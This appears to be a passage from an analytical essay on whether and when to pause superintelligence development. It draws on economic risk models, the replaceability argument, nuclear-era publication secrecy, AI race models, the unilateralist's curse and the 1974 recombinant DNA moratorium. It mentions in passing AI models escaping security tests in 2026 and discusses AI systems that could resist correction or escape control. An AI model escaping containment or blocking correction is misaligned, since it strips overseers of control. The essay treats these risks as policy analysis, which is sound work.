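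The 2003 paper also considered someone who cares only about existing people, and who would therefore have to weigh the danger of a catastrophe against the danger of dying of old age first. The 2026 paper works out that case in detail. Cutting the risk of catastrophe by 0.75 percentage points would justify a delay of about one year if only existing people count, and of more than seven million years if all possible people do. Few people hold a pure form of either view. A reply in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends concern for existing people as one part of a more complex ethics.

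In *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, Clancy (2023) asks whether it would be good to pause all science for a year, if science will eventually let small groups engineer deadly viruses. The pause would delay that dangerous period by a year, but people would lose a year of discoveries. Clancy estimates that those discoveries raise a person's lifetime welfare by about 0.13 percent through higher income and 0.26 percent through longer life. In his simplest model, a parent cares about a child and a grandchild. Without the pause, both face an extra year of danger, but only the grandchild benefits from the discoveries. The parent should want the pause only if the new viruses would kill more than about 0.2 percent of people a year. In Clancy's preferred model, the threshold is 0.12 percent.

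Forecasts from a tournament on existential risk imply an added death rate of only 0.002 to 0.04 percent a year, so science easily passes this test. The answer changes once Clancy includes the chance that science ends civilisation. The tournament's experts on the subject put the yearly risk of extinction about 140 times higher than its superforecasters, who have a proven record of short-term prediction. If the experts are right, in one version of the model faster science does more harm than good for anyone who values the long-run future at more than 100 years of present welfare. Only someone who places an enormous value on the future should object to faster science if the superforecasters are right.

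### How much risk is growth worth?

AI could also make people much richer. The Stanford economist Charles Jones modeled how much danger that would justify. In his first model, from *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but brings a 1 percent chance of extinction each year. An average American values a year of life at about $250,000, or six times what they consume in a year. As people grow richer, they value staying alive more and extra consumption less. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the risk.

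How long people should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, which economists call log utility, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a one in three chance of extinction. If extra consumption loses its value faster, so that welfare has a ceiling, they should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a 4 percent chance of extinction. If the risk is 2 percent a year, they should not start in either case.

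Jones's second model treats the danger as a single gamble at the launch. The table gives the highest chance of extinction worth accepting.

| How quickly extra consumption loses value | 10 percent growth | 10 percent growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (close to log utility) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

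In the lower two rows, even infinite wealth justifies little extra risk, because people who are already comfortable gain little from it. Halving the death rate justifies much more risk, because longer life is the same kind of good that extinction would take away.

In Jones's model, giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on whether AI reduces the death rate. With infinite consumption, a risk aversion of 2 and no fall in the death rate, it lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent. If AI also halves the death rate, it raises the acceptable risk from 30 to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer. The apparent conflict with *Astronomical Waste* arises because Bostrom compared reaching a good future sooner with reaching it later, whereas Jones compares using AI now with never using it. A pause would only delay the longer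 lives that a society in Jones's model gives up forever by refusing to use AI.

Jones acknowledges that waiting for a lower risk may be better than either choice. Houlden (2024) extended *The AI Dilemma* by adding pauses to its model. In August 2025 he corrected an error in the code, and the new results favoured a pause in some cases.

### Is standing still safe?

Waiting looks worse in all these comparisons if the world is already dangerous. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) point out in *Existential Risk and Growth* that a halt in technology would leave people living indefinitely with the risks they already face, such as nuclear war. Suppose that the present stage of technology carries a 0.5 percent chance of catastrophe each year and that a safer stage lies beyond it. The total risk before reaching that stage is about 18 percent if society takes 40 years to get there, but just under 10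 percent if it takes 20.

This works only if later technology is safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an economic reason to expect that it will be. Richer societies gain less from extra consumption, so they will spend more on safety. The yearly risk could then rise and later fall as countries develop, as some forms of pollution have. A later version of the paper, *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025), concludes that the rate of technological growth that minimises total risk is typically above zero and may be high.

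The argument is weaker against a pause in a single dangerous field. It assumes that all technologies speed up together, and the 2024 paper shows that total risk can rise if dangerous technologies speed up while safeguards do not. It also concerns dangers that last as long as society remains at a given stage of technology, which faster progress shortens. If the danger comes from the experiment that leads to the next stage, doing it sooner does not make it safer. Wealth may also come too late to help. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) warns that if developers lock in an AI system's values before people recognise the danger, society may never take the necessary precautions, even once it could afford them.

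### Safety that comes from building

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in *Searching for Safety* (1988) that danger and safety usually come from the same activities. His opening example was jogging, which raises the chance of a heart attack during the run but lowers it for the rest of the day, so a person who avoids running ends up less safe. Wildavsky criticised regulators for wanting "trial without error", in which developers must prove that something is safe before anyone tries it. He thought people cannot list most dangers in advance, and so do better to run many small trials, catch errors while they are small, and build up wealth and knowledge that will help with any surprise. He accepted that planning ahead works better when people know which danger is coming.

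Max More, a transhumanist philosopher, turned similar ideas into a rule meant to replace the precautionary principle. *The Proactionary Principle* holds that the freedom to innovate is highly valuable, even critical, to humanity, and that anyone who proposes a restriction must account for what would be lost. A later version puts the burden of proof on those who propose restrictions. Kevin Kelly reworked the principle on his blog, The Technium, as five rules that start with forecasting and end with redirecting a harmful technology instead of banning it. These rules suit products whose harms people can notice and repair. They are risky when the first serious harm might leave no chance to recover, because the work would continue until critics proved a danger that nobody could safely demonstrate.

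In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that both sides now cite. Early in a technology's life, people could easily change it but do not know what needs changing. By the time they find out, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Supporters of going ahead conclude that people have to use a technology to understand it, while supporters of restraint conclude that by then it may be too late. Collingridge himself advised people to prefer technologies they can correct cheaply, and to look for errors early. On that advice, an AI company should release a model through its own servers, where the company can still change or withdraw it, before letting anyone download a copy.

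Some preparation needs the technology itself, because weak AI models may not behave like highly capable ones. Capable models can also help with the research. Bostrom therefore expects a "safety windfall" once developers have a system ready to launch, with very rapid progress for weeks or months and fairly fast progress for about another year. He advises developers to build the system quickly and then pause before releasing it widely, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth." This assumes that they can keep the finished system contained while they study it, which they can't take for granted after the break-ins of 2026, when AI models escaped from security tests.

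In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models an 18-month period in which AI advances from automating software engineering to surpassing top human experts at nearly everything, and calculates when a pause would do the most good. In the model, a month's pause lowers the total risk if the safety knowledge gained, multiplied by the danger still ahead, exceeds the danger of running existing models for another month. At the start, the benefit is about 50 times the added danger. From about month 16, a pause does more harm than good, because the existing models are already dangerous and little development remains for the new knowledge to make safer.

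Gan assumes that development at full speed has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. This figure comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurement. In Gan's model, a 12-month pause at the start, with the freed computing power going to safety research, cuts the risk to 15 percent. Waiting for stronger models before pausing helps noticeably only if they make safety research more productive and the lessons of weaker models also go out of date. If research becomes three times as productive and half of the early knowledge is lost, the best time to pause is around month 9, but this lowers the risk only from 30 percent to 27. The need for capable models is therefore a reason to save some of a pause for later, but in Gan's model the timing matters far less than pausing at all.

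Trial and error works only if people survive the error and its lesson still applies to the next version. People survived those break-ins, and developers learned from them. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a hostile review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, expects this to continue because markets and societies would respond to an AI system and limit what it could do. That is plausible for systems that people can still switch off. But a system that could stop people from correcting it might make an error that nobody could fix, and success with weaker systems may not show how it would behave.

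### A disputed case of costly caution

Golden Rice shows how hard it is to measure what is lost through caution, even afterwards. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries, so scientists engineered the rice to contain beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. They announced it in 2000, but no country approved it for farming until the Philippines did in 2021. A Philippine court revoked that approval in 2024.

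In *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014), the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that a decade of delay in introducing Golden Rice had led to the loss of about 1.4 million years of life in India. They calculated that waiting made sense only if the government thought the rice would impose costs of at least $199 million a year.

Their estimate assumes that the rice was ready in 2000. The first version contained less than 2 micrograms of beta-carotene and related pigments per gram, and developers did not report a version with up to 37 micrograms until 2005. Glenn Davis Stone and Dominic Glover, who study farming and development, argued in 2016 that the main obstacle was breeding, since the rice still yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew. In 2017, Indian researchers reported that crossing one version into a popular local rice produced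 stunted plants with pale leaves. Ingo Potrykus, one of the inventors, blames regulation for most of the delay, and supporters add that the rules caused some of the breeding problems by making field trials slow and expensive.

Caution probably caused deaths, but the 1.4 million figure rests on the assumption that caution caused the whole delay. If half of the delay came from breeding problems that would have arisen anyway, the loss caused by caution was about half as large.

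### How a pause can backfire

A pause can also fail to make people safer. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways this could happen, but doesn't estimate how likely they are. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse a later one that they need. If governments exempt military projects, work may move from companies to armies, which are more secretive and more interested in destructive uses. If campaigners demand a pause and don't get it, and no disaster follows, people may stop listening to them.

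American research on in vitro fertilisation shows that restrictions can shift work to the private sector, and that a temporary restriction can last for years. From 1975, federally funded research on the technique needed approval from an ethics board. The board concluded in 1979 that such research could be acceptable, but the government let the board lapse in 1980 and never replaced it. This left projects with no way to get the required approval, until Congress dropped the requirement in 1993. Meanwhile, private clinics developed the treatment without the ethical review that came with federal money.

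Bostrom suggests another way a pause could become permanent. A swimmer at the edge of cold water can decide "not yet" every minute, for the same reason each time. Likewise, if the officials who control a launch are usually healthy and middle-aged, each group may prefer to leave the gamble to its successors.

A pause may also end with a sudden jump. Computing power keeps growing while AI developers wait, and in Gan's scenario it doubles every six months. After a year, a company would have four times as much, and if it resumed working as it had before, its research would go about twice as fast at the same level of capability. Society would then have less time to adapt to each new model. The growth in computing power also makes it easier to cheat on a pause. Gan calculates in a second paper, *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), that a rival secretly breaking an agreed pause would need 12 months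 to catch up if it began cheating at the start, but less than six if it began two years later.

Developers could avoid the jump by limiting research after the pause too. In Gan's scenario, a company that resumed a year late could follow its original schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety research or customers. For some technologies, though, any later start may be riskier. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, asked 67 experts about a moratorium until 2040 on creating computer systems capable of subjective experience. Opinions were mixed but slightly favourable. Some opponents feared that people would create such systems anyway, later and with more at stake.

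If only one country pauses, developers can continue the work elsewhere. A strictly enforced worldwide pause would stop them, but it could also be harder to end. Bostrom points out that no competitor's progress would put pressure on governments to lift it. A global pause therefore needs a firm date or test for ending it more than a local one does, and its enforcers should not be the only people who decide whether that test has been met.

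## Should a scientist hold back if others will carry on?

A scientist who refuses dangerous work usually cannot stop others from doing it. According to the replaceability argument, holding back is pointless because someone else will do the work anyway. An online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes Elon Musk using this argument in June 2025 to explain why he had joined the race to build AI: "it's happening whether I do it or not".

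### What one refusal changes

In *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, the Oxford philosopher Glover (1975) considered a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist admits that the country would do better without such research but says, correctly, that another applicant would take the job. Glover found this argument hard to answer, especially for people who judge actions by their consequences. He also noticed that it could excuse nearly any crime, since even a hired killer could say that someone else would have done the job.

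Glover first dealt with a weaker excuse, that one person's contribution is too small to matter. In his example, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch, a bowl of 100 beans. They return a week later with moral doubts, so this time each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed no one, but the villagers go just as hungry. He concluded that when harm is a matter of degree, each contributor is responsible for a fraction of it.

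This does not defeat the weapons scientist's excuse that someone else would do the work, because a replacement would do the same harm. But replacements are seldom perfect. Suppose that 1,000 equally useful researchers work on a project with a 1 percent chance of killing a million people, an average of 10,000 deaths, and that the danger rises in proportion to the work done. Each researcher's share is ten deaths. If a replacement would do only 90 percent as much work, refusing the job still prevents one death on average.

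Refusals can also delay a project. If losing 100 researchers would delay it by a year, losing one would delay it by three or four days, or about nine hours if a replacement did 90 percent of the work. A few hours matter little by themselves, but many people may refuse, and others can use the delay to prepare.

Some people answer the replaceability argument by asking what would happen if everyone acted that way. Glover thought this reply failed because the argument only covers taking such a job when another biologist would otherwise take it. If every qualified biologist did that, again nothing would change.

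Glover put more weight on side effects. A scientist who refuses the job can do useful work instead, whereas the other applicants may not care whether their work is useful. If the scientist takes the job, the disappointed applicants will probably only complain about the shortage of posts. If the scientist refuses on principle, colleagues may think a little less of weapons research, and the scientist can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Refusals may also spread, as in a run on a currency, where each sale makes others less willing to hold it. He called such processes spirals and warned that people often cannot tell where one will start.

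A scientist might instead take the job and work as slowly as possible without getting fired. Glover doubted that anyone could keep this up, because constant deceit in one part of life tends to spread to the rest.

Glover accepted that the replaceability argument sometimes succeeds. A scientist with little influence, a large family and no other job offers might do more harm than good by refusing. In such cases many people appeal to complicity, the idea that a person should not take part in an evil even if it will happen anyway. Glover called this the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the Russian novelist's remark that the lie may come into the world, but not through him. He rejected it because people who put their own moral purity first often leave others to suffer the consequences.

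His objection is strong when refusing makes things worse for someone else. In an example he took from the philosopher Bernard Williams, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and a visitor can save nineteen by shooting one. But if a replacement would do exactly the same work, refusing harms nobody except perhaps the scientist and their family. In that case, the replaceability argument can show at most that taking the job is permissible, not that there is a reason to take it.

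### The uranium secret

The early history of nuclear weapons is a good test of the argument, because several groups were working on the same problem and their letters survive. Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Two years later he proposed that physicists in a few friendly countries share dangerous results only with one another. British physicists showed little interest. He complained that many people would think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late", according to Weart's history of the episode, *Scientists with a secret*.

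News of uranium fission reached New York in January 1939. A chain reaction would be possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. Szilard asked Enrico Fermi to keep work on this question secret, and Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be cautious, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought it meant assuming one would happen and taking precautions.

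On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris that a chain reaction might lead to extremely dangerous bombs, and that he might cable later about withholding results. When weeks passed without a cable, Joliot's team assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

Fermi's and Szilard's groups at Columbia University had found the same thing. Fermi believed that publication was basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to follow the majority and asked the journal to hold the papers. On 31 March Szilard's friend Victor Weisskopf cabled a plan to Paris. Physicists would send their papers to journals as usual, to establish who had been first, but the journals would delay printing them. Copies would go privately to cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. Two leading British physicists supported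 the plan, and a group in Washington promised to cooperate. Niels Bohr went along with it, although he doubted it would work.

Joliot refused. His team thought a bomb was many years away, if anyone could build one at all. They did not believe every laboratory would keep to a pact promoted by two refugees, and they feared losing credit and money to rivals who published. They were also reacting to a news agency's mistaken report that the Washington group had already made their discovery. The letters and cables that Joliot and Szilard exchanged show that Joliot accepted the principle of an agreement, but objected that it could work only if it covered every laboratory able to do the research.

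On 22 April the French published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true figure is about 2.5, but the paper convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. George Thomson decided to warn the British government, and scientists in Germany wrote to the education ministry and the War Office. Weart concludes that the paper set off official research programmes in both countries, and perhaps in the Soviet Union.

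Joliot was less replaceable than he thought. He and his colleagues believed that scientists everywhere were working on the question, but Weart found only one other team doing a similar experiment, at Columbia, and that team was willing to wait. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), the Polish physicist Joseph Rotblat had also noticed the extra neutrons and at first vowed to tell no one. Silence might have gained only months, since fission was already public knowledge. But war was five months away, and the German letters might have come later or not at all.

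The second attempt at secrecy worked better. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper arguing that a nuclear reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. He also persuaded Louis Turner of Princeton to withhold a paper predicting that reactors could make a new element, later named plutonium, that would undergo fission. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had meanwhile found that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so a reactor could use it to slow neutrons and help keep a chain reaction going without losing too many of them. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the result secret, but he complied after the physicist in charge of the Columbia group made the same request.

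German scientists measured carbon later in 1940 and wrongly concluded that it absorbed too many neutrons. They turned to heavy hydrogen, which was rare, and never got enough of it. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure for carbon might conceivably have changed the course of the war. The secrecy also hindered the Allies, because the British too treated carbon as an unlikely choice.

In June 1940 two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards plutonium without seeing its connection to fission, and scientists as far away as Britain protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors to send every fission paper to a committee of physicists before printing it. Within weeks the committee controlled all American publication on fission, without government help. Breit's plan succeeded partly because France was falling to the German army, and partly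 because he needed only a few editors to agree. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley wrote that he would have opposed the plan six months earlier.

Szilard and Breit restricted the publication of fission research while the research itself continued. The secrecy probably slowed the German nuclear project, but many of the physicists who kept it went on to build the atomic bomb.

### Rotblat and the advisers

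Rotblat had moved to England by the time war broke out, and he told colleagues there about his idea for a bomb because he feared Germany would build one first. Bostrom and colleagues overstate his part when they say this triggered the British bomb project, since Thomson had been worried since the spring. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat’s Interview*, recorded in 1989, Rotblat said that fear of the Germans was his only reason for working on the bomb.

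Rotblat arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944. At dinner that March, he heard General Leslie Groves, the head of the American project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an ally. Late that year Rotblat learned that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, and he asked to leave. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from his memoir of the episode, lists the reasons that colleagues with similar doubts gave for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether the bomb would work, the motive that Oppenheimer later described in his testimony. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought that most scientists had no moral doubts and were content to let others decide how to use their work.

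His departure did not noticeably delay the bomb, which the Americans tested the following July. It could not influence his colleagues much either, because security officers had forbidden him to give his reasons. They had compiled a file accusing him of spying, but admitted it was worthless after he refuted it. He and James Chadwick, the head of the British team, agreed to say that he was leaving because he was worried about his wife in Poland.

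Rotblat's refusal had its main effects later, through the alternative work that Glover thought mattered. He switched to medical physics and helped found the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed disarmament. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. In *Retrospective*, Holdren calls him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds. If dozens of senior physicists had left with him, the result might have been different, but each would have had to act without knowing what the others would do.

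Scientists who stayed could still argue about how to use the bomb. On 11 June 1945 a committee of seven scientists at the project's Chicago laboratory, chaired by James Franck and including Szilard, signed the Franck Report. They argued that America could not keep its monopoly for long, and that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust needed to control the weapon. They proposed demonstrating the bomb to other countries first, in a desert or on a barren island. Five days later a scientific panel that included Oppenheimer and Fermi advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. The government bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, but the report's arguments helped shape the scientists' campaign for international control after the war.

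Szilard also wrote a petition to President Truman that July. Edward Teller considered helping but dropped the idea after Oppenheimer told him that scientists had no business applying political pressure. According to the Nuclear Museum, Teller was later ashamed of having listened, and Groves did all he could to keep the petition from Truman. Glover hoped a refusal would influence others, but a respected colleague can also discourage people from getting involved.

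The advisers of 1949 had more authority. After the first Soviet atomic test that August, the Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee whether to start a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. In a report dated 30 October, all eight members at the meeting advised against it, but they gave two sets of reasons.

Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that the hydrogen bomb "should never be produced", because it could become a weapon of genocide. They would have held back even if the Soviet Union did not. They thought that refusing would set an example, and that the United States could use its large stock of atomic bombs to retaliate against a Soviet hydrogen bomb attack. Fermi and Isidor Rabi called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light", but coupled their advice with a proposal that the United States invite other countries to pledge not to develop it.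 They expected that existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge.

President Truman overruled the committee three months later, and the United States exploded its first full hydrogen device in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. The report stayed secret for more than twenty years, so it could not start a series of refusals, each encouraging the next.

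Historians still dispute whether restraint would have worked. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Soviet leaders would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that America could have waited safely, because it was far enough ahead to respond to a Soviet test. Both may be right, since America might have lost little by waiting even if the Soviet Union had carried on.

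### Why rivals cut corners

People who stay in a race because others are racing may also make it more dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of teams competing to develop the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of ability and chooses a level of precautions, s, from 0 to 1. The team with the highest ability minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

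A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins. If e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that there are n teams and that their abilities fall at random between 0 and μ. If no team knows anyone's ability, even its own, each settles on the same level of precautions:

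s = μ / (e × n), or 1 if that is more than 1

A team that cuts its precautions slightly is more likely to win, but its AI is also more dangerous if it does. With more competitors, each team is less likely to win, so it gives the extra danger less weight, while overtaking the others is still worth as much. Greater enmity between teams makes overtaking worth more. A high μ weakens the incentive to cut precautions, because ability then matters more and cutting them gains a team little.

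The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Surprisingly, information about teams' abilities makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, while one that does not know its ability must choose precautions suited to an average team. If everyone knows everyone's ability, the leader takes only as much care as its lead allows. With e at 1, a leader ahead by 0.2 sets its precautions at 0.2. Some of the other patterns have exceptions. When ability and enmity both matter little, sharing all the information can be safer than each team knowing only its own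 strength. Adding teams can reduce the danger when ability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, because a weak team is then less likely to win.

Information can still reduce the pressure to race if it shows that the leader is far ahead. Rotblat lost his reason for working on the bomb once he learned that Germany had stopped trying to build one. The army carried on, partly because it had found other uses for the bomb.

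The model can also be used to reply to the replaceability argument. If one of five teams withdraws and nobody takes its place, the chance of disaster in the bottom row's first column falls from 60 to 50 percent, even though four teams carry on. But the model treats all teams as alike at the start, so it cannot show what happens when the most careful one leaves. It also assumes that the first AI determines the whole outcome and that the teams cannot make agreements. Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging teams.

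### When one optimist is enough

A group can act rashly even if its members aren't competing. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of five independent teams has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 59 percent, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41 percent. With 20 teams, that chance rises to 88 percent. The most optimistic team decides for everyone, a problem that Bostrom and colleagues call the unilateralist's curse.

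The problem resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. It can arise even when every team wants what is best for everyone and is as likely to be too gloomy as too hopeful. Only an error on the hopeful side leads to action, and one such error may be enough. The reverse happens when every team has a veto, because the gloomiest team can then block a good project.

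These percentages assume that the teams make their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same flawed study, they would be right or wrong together, and the chance would stay at 10 percent however many teams there were. Real teams usually fall between these two cases.

Refusing has less effect when many others can act. If one of five teams gives up the project, the chance that someone proceeds falls from 41 to 34 percent. If one of 20 teams does, it falls only from 88 to 86 percent. When there are many teams, persuading the others to wait reduces that chance far more than refusing alone.

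Bostrom and colleagues therefore propose a principle of conformity, under which people who could act alone become less willing to do so. They can first share their evidence and reasoning. If they cannot talk, each can ask how good the project would look if everyone else had decided against it, and require a larger expected benefit before acting. Or they can defer to the group, as Fermi did when he agreed to follow the majority on publication. If the five teams acted only when at least three of them judged the project safe, the chance of a harmful decision would fall from 41 percent to under 1 percent.

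But deferring to the group can silence a dissenter who is right. Suppose that a project would be beneficial, and that each of the five teams has a 60 percent chance of wrongly thinking it harmful. If the teams act independently, at least one will go ahead 92 percent of the time. If they follow the majority, the project will go ahead only 32 percent of the time. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, an essay on a discussion site, makes this objection with examples such as Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands. It quotes Bostrom and colleagues admitting that universal conformity might not have done more good than harm in the past.

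They reply that the curse can be real even if other pressures, such as punishment and fear of ridicule, have made people act alone too rarely. Some readers of the essay answered that new technologies let one person do damage that nobody can undo, so past successes are a poor guide. One suggested people should "think unilaterally, act multilaterally", which would protect a dissenter's right to argue but not to take the risk alone.

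That rule would suit many dangerous experiments, but its results depend on who is in the group. Szilard was a dissenter in 1939, when Fermi, Bohr and Joliot all thought a bomb unlikely. A vote of leading physicists that January would probably have favoured publication, but in March the small group at Columbia agreed to delay it.

### When two states might both stop

Governments often use the replaceability argument against a pause, since a country that stops may lose to one that does not. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, May 2026) examines when two self-interested states would gain from a moratorium on superintelligence. Two of its seven authors have ties to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition, so their assumptions need checking.

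Each state chooses once, either to race or to pause. Racing makes a state faster, but if it wins there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its AI, a figure based loosely on surveys of researchers. Pausing removes that danger. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage. If a state loses control, both states lose C, which can be greater than 1. The model also includes the leader's head start and σ, which measures how uncertain the race's outcome is.

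An outcome is stable if neither state could do better by changing its own choice alone. For two evenly matched states, the paper's formulas give the following thresholds for C:

| Conditions | Both race if C is below | Both pause, whatever the other does, if C is above |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all (W = 1), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Smaller prize (W = 0.7), low uncertainty (σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |
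| Winner takes all (W = 1), more uncertainty (σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |

Between the two thresholds, each state will pause if it expects the other to, and race otherwise. The paper calls this a world of trust. Joliot faced a similar problem in 1939, when he accepted a pact in principle but doubted that the other laboratories would keep it. A smaller prize or a less predictable race makes a pause easier to sustain, because a state then gains less by racing.

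A large lead makes the states' interests diverge. Suppose the leader would win 95 percent of the time if both states made the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. The leader would pause however small C was, since it would probably win anyway. The other state would race unless C was above about 3.9, because taking risks would be its best chance of catching up.

In the model's moratorium, both states pause, but one still eventually builds superintelligence safely, and the leader keeps its advantage. The results therefore apply to slower, safer development, not to a permanent ban. The model also assumes that both states agree on C, and it leaves out the problem of checking that a rival has stopped. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that real races unfold over many moves, and expect that a moratorium would be harder to sustain with more states.

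They argue that governments are coming to see losing control as more harmful, citing open letters, opinion polls, international summits and an executive order on AI safety that President Biden signed in October 2023. This is weak evidence about how the two leading powers would act, because most of the polling is American and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

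## What happened when biologists stopped their own experiments?

Only real cases can show whether scientists keep an agreement to stop, since models of a race are limited to showing when rivals would gain by stopping together. Since 1974 biologists have tried to stop four kinds of work: moving genes between species, giving dangerous viruses new abilities, editing genes that children will inherit, and building organisms from mirror-image molecules.

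### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to join DNA from different organisms and get bacteria to copy the result. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to insert DNA from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. The virus causes tumours in rodents, and Berg postponed the experiment when other biologists objected. By 1974 several groups were planning similar work.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), a letter published in *Science* on 26 July, asked scientists worldwide to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. Some strains of *E. coli* live in people and exchange genes with other bacteria, so the eleven signatories feared that the new genes might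 spread and perhaps cause cancer or other diseases. They admitted that they were judging "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that the delay would mean losing some worthwhile science.

The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the letter as requesting a moratorium on recombinant DNA research, which it says scientists universally observed even though many protested. The request was narrower, since Berg and his colleagues asked researchers only to think carefully before adding ordinary animal DNA to bacteria and left much other work alone. That probably made the stop easier to keep. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main technique, signed the letter even though they had a lot to lose by it. Nobody inspected laboratories, so "universally observed" means that no one has found a breach.

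The letter also set out how the stop might end, calling for an international meeting early the next year and for a committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to oversee experiments on the hazards. About 150 people met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. The historian Luis Campos calls the meeting "incredibly messy and human" (quoted in Ornes, 2026, *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*). Nobel laureates argued on both sides, and according to Campos, the participants started on guidelines only after the lawyers among them mentioned liability.

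The biologists replaced the pause with graded containment, in which precautions increased with the estimated danger. Researchers could do the safest experiments in an ordinary laboratory but needed sealed rooms and filtered air for riskier ones. They would also use bacteria bred to die outside the laboratory. A few experiments, such as those with DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, remained off limits. In June 1976, NIH turned these ideas into rules for the scientists it funded.

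The signatories had asked for a delay until scientists had either evaluated the hazards better or found ways to prevent the molecules from spreading. Seven months was too short to evaluate the hazards, so scientists at the Asilomar meeting relied on containment. Reassuring evidence came later, from work done under the new rules. In 1977 biologists discovered that most animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so the genes would seldom work in bacteria by accident. In 1979 NIH scientists reported that mice exposed to bacteria carrying a mouse virus's DNA caught the virus far less easily than mice exposed to the virus itself. NIH had begun relaxing its rules by then, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special approval.

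### Bird flu and other dangerous viruses

In the interviews that Kempner and her co-authors conducted in 2002 and 2003, one scientist said every microbiologist knew not to make a more virulent pathogen. In 2011 two groups did something close to that. Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin separately altered H5N1 bird flu viruses so that they spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Such work is called gain-of-function research because it gives an organism new or stronger abilities. H5N1 had killed about 60 percent of the nearly 600 people known to have caught it, but it hardly ever passed from one person to another. Both groups wanted to know whether it could start to spread more easily between people in nature. Critics feared that an altered virus might escape, or that someone would copy the method.

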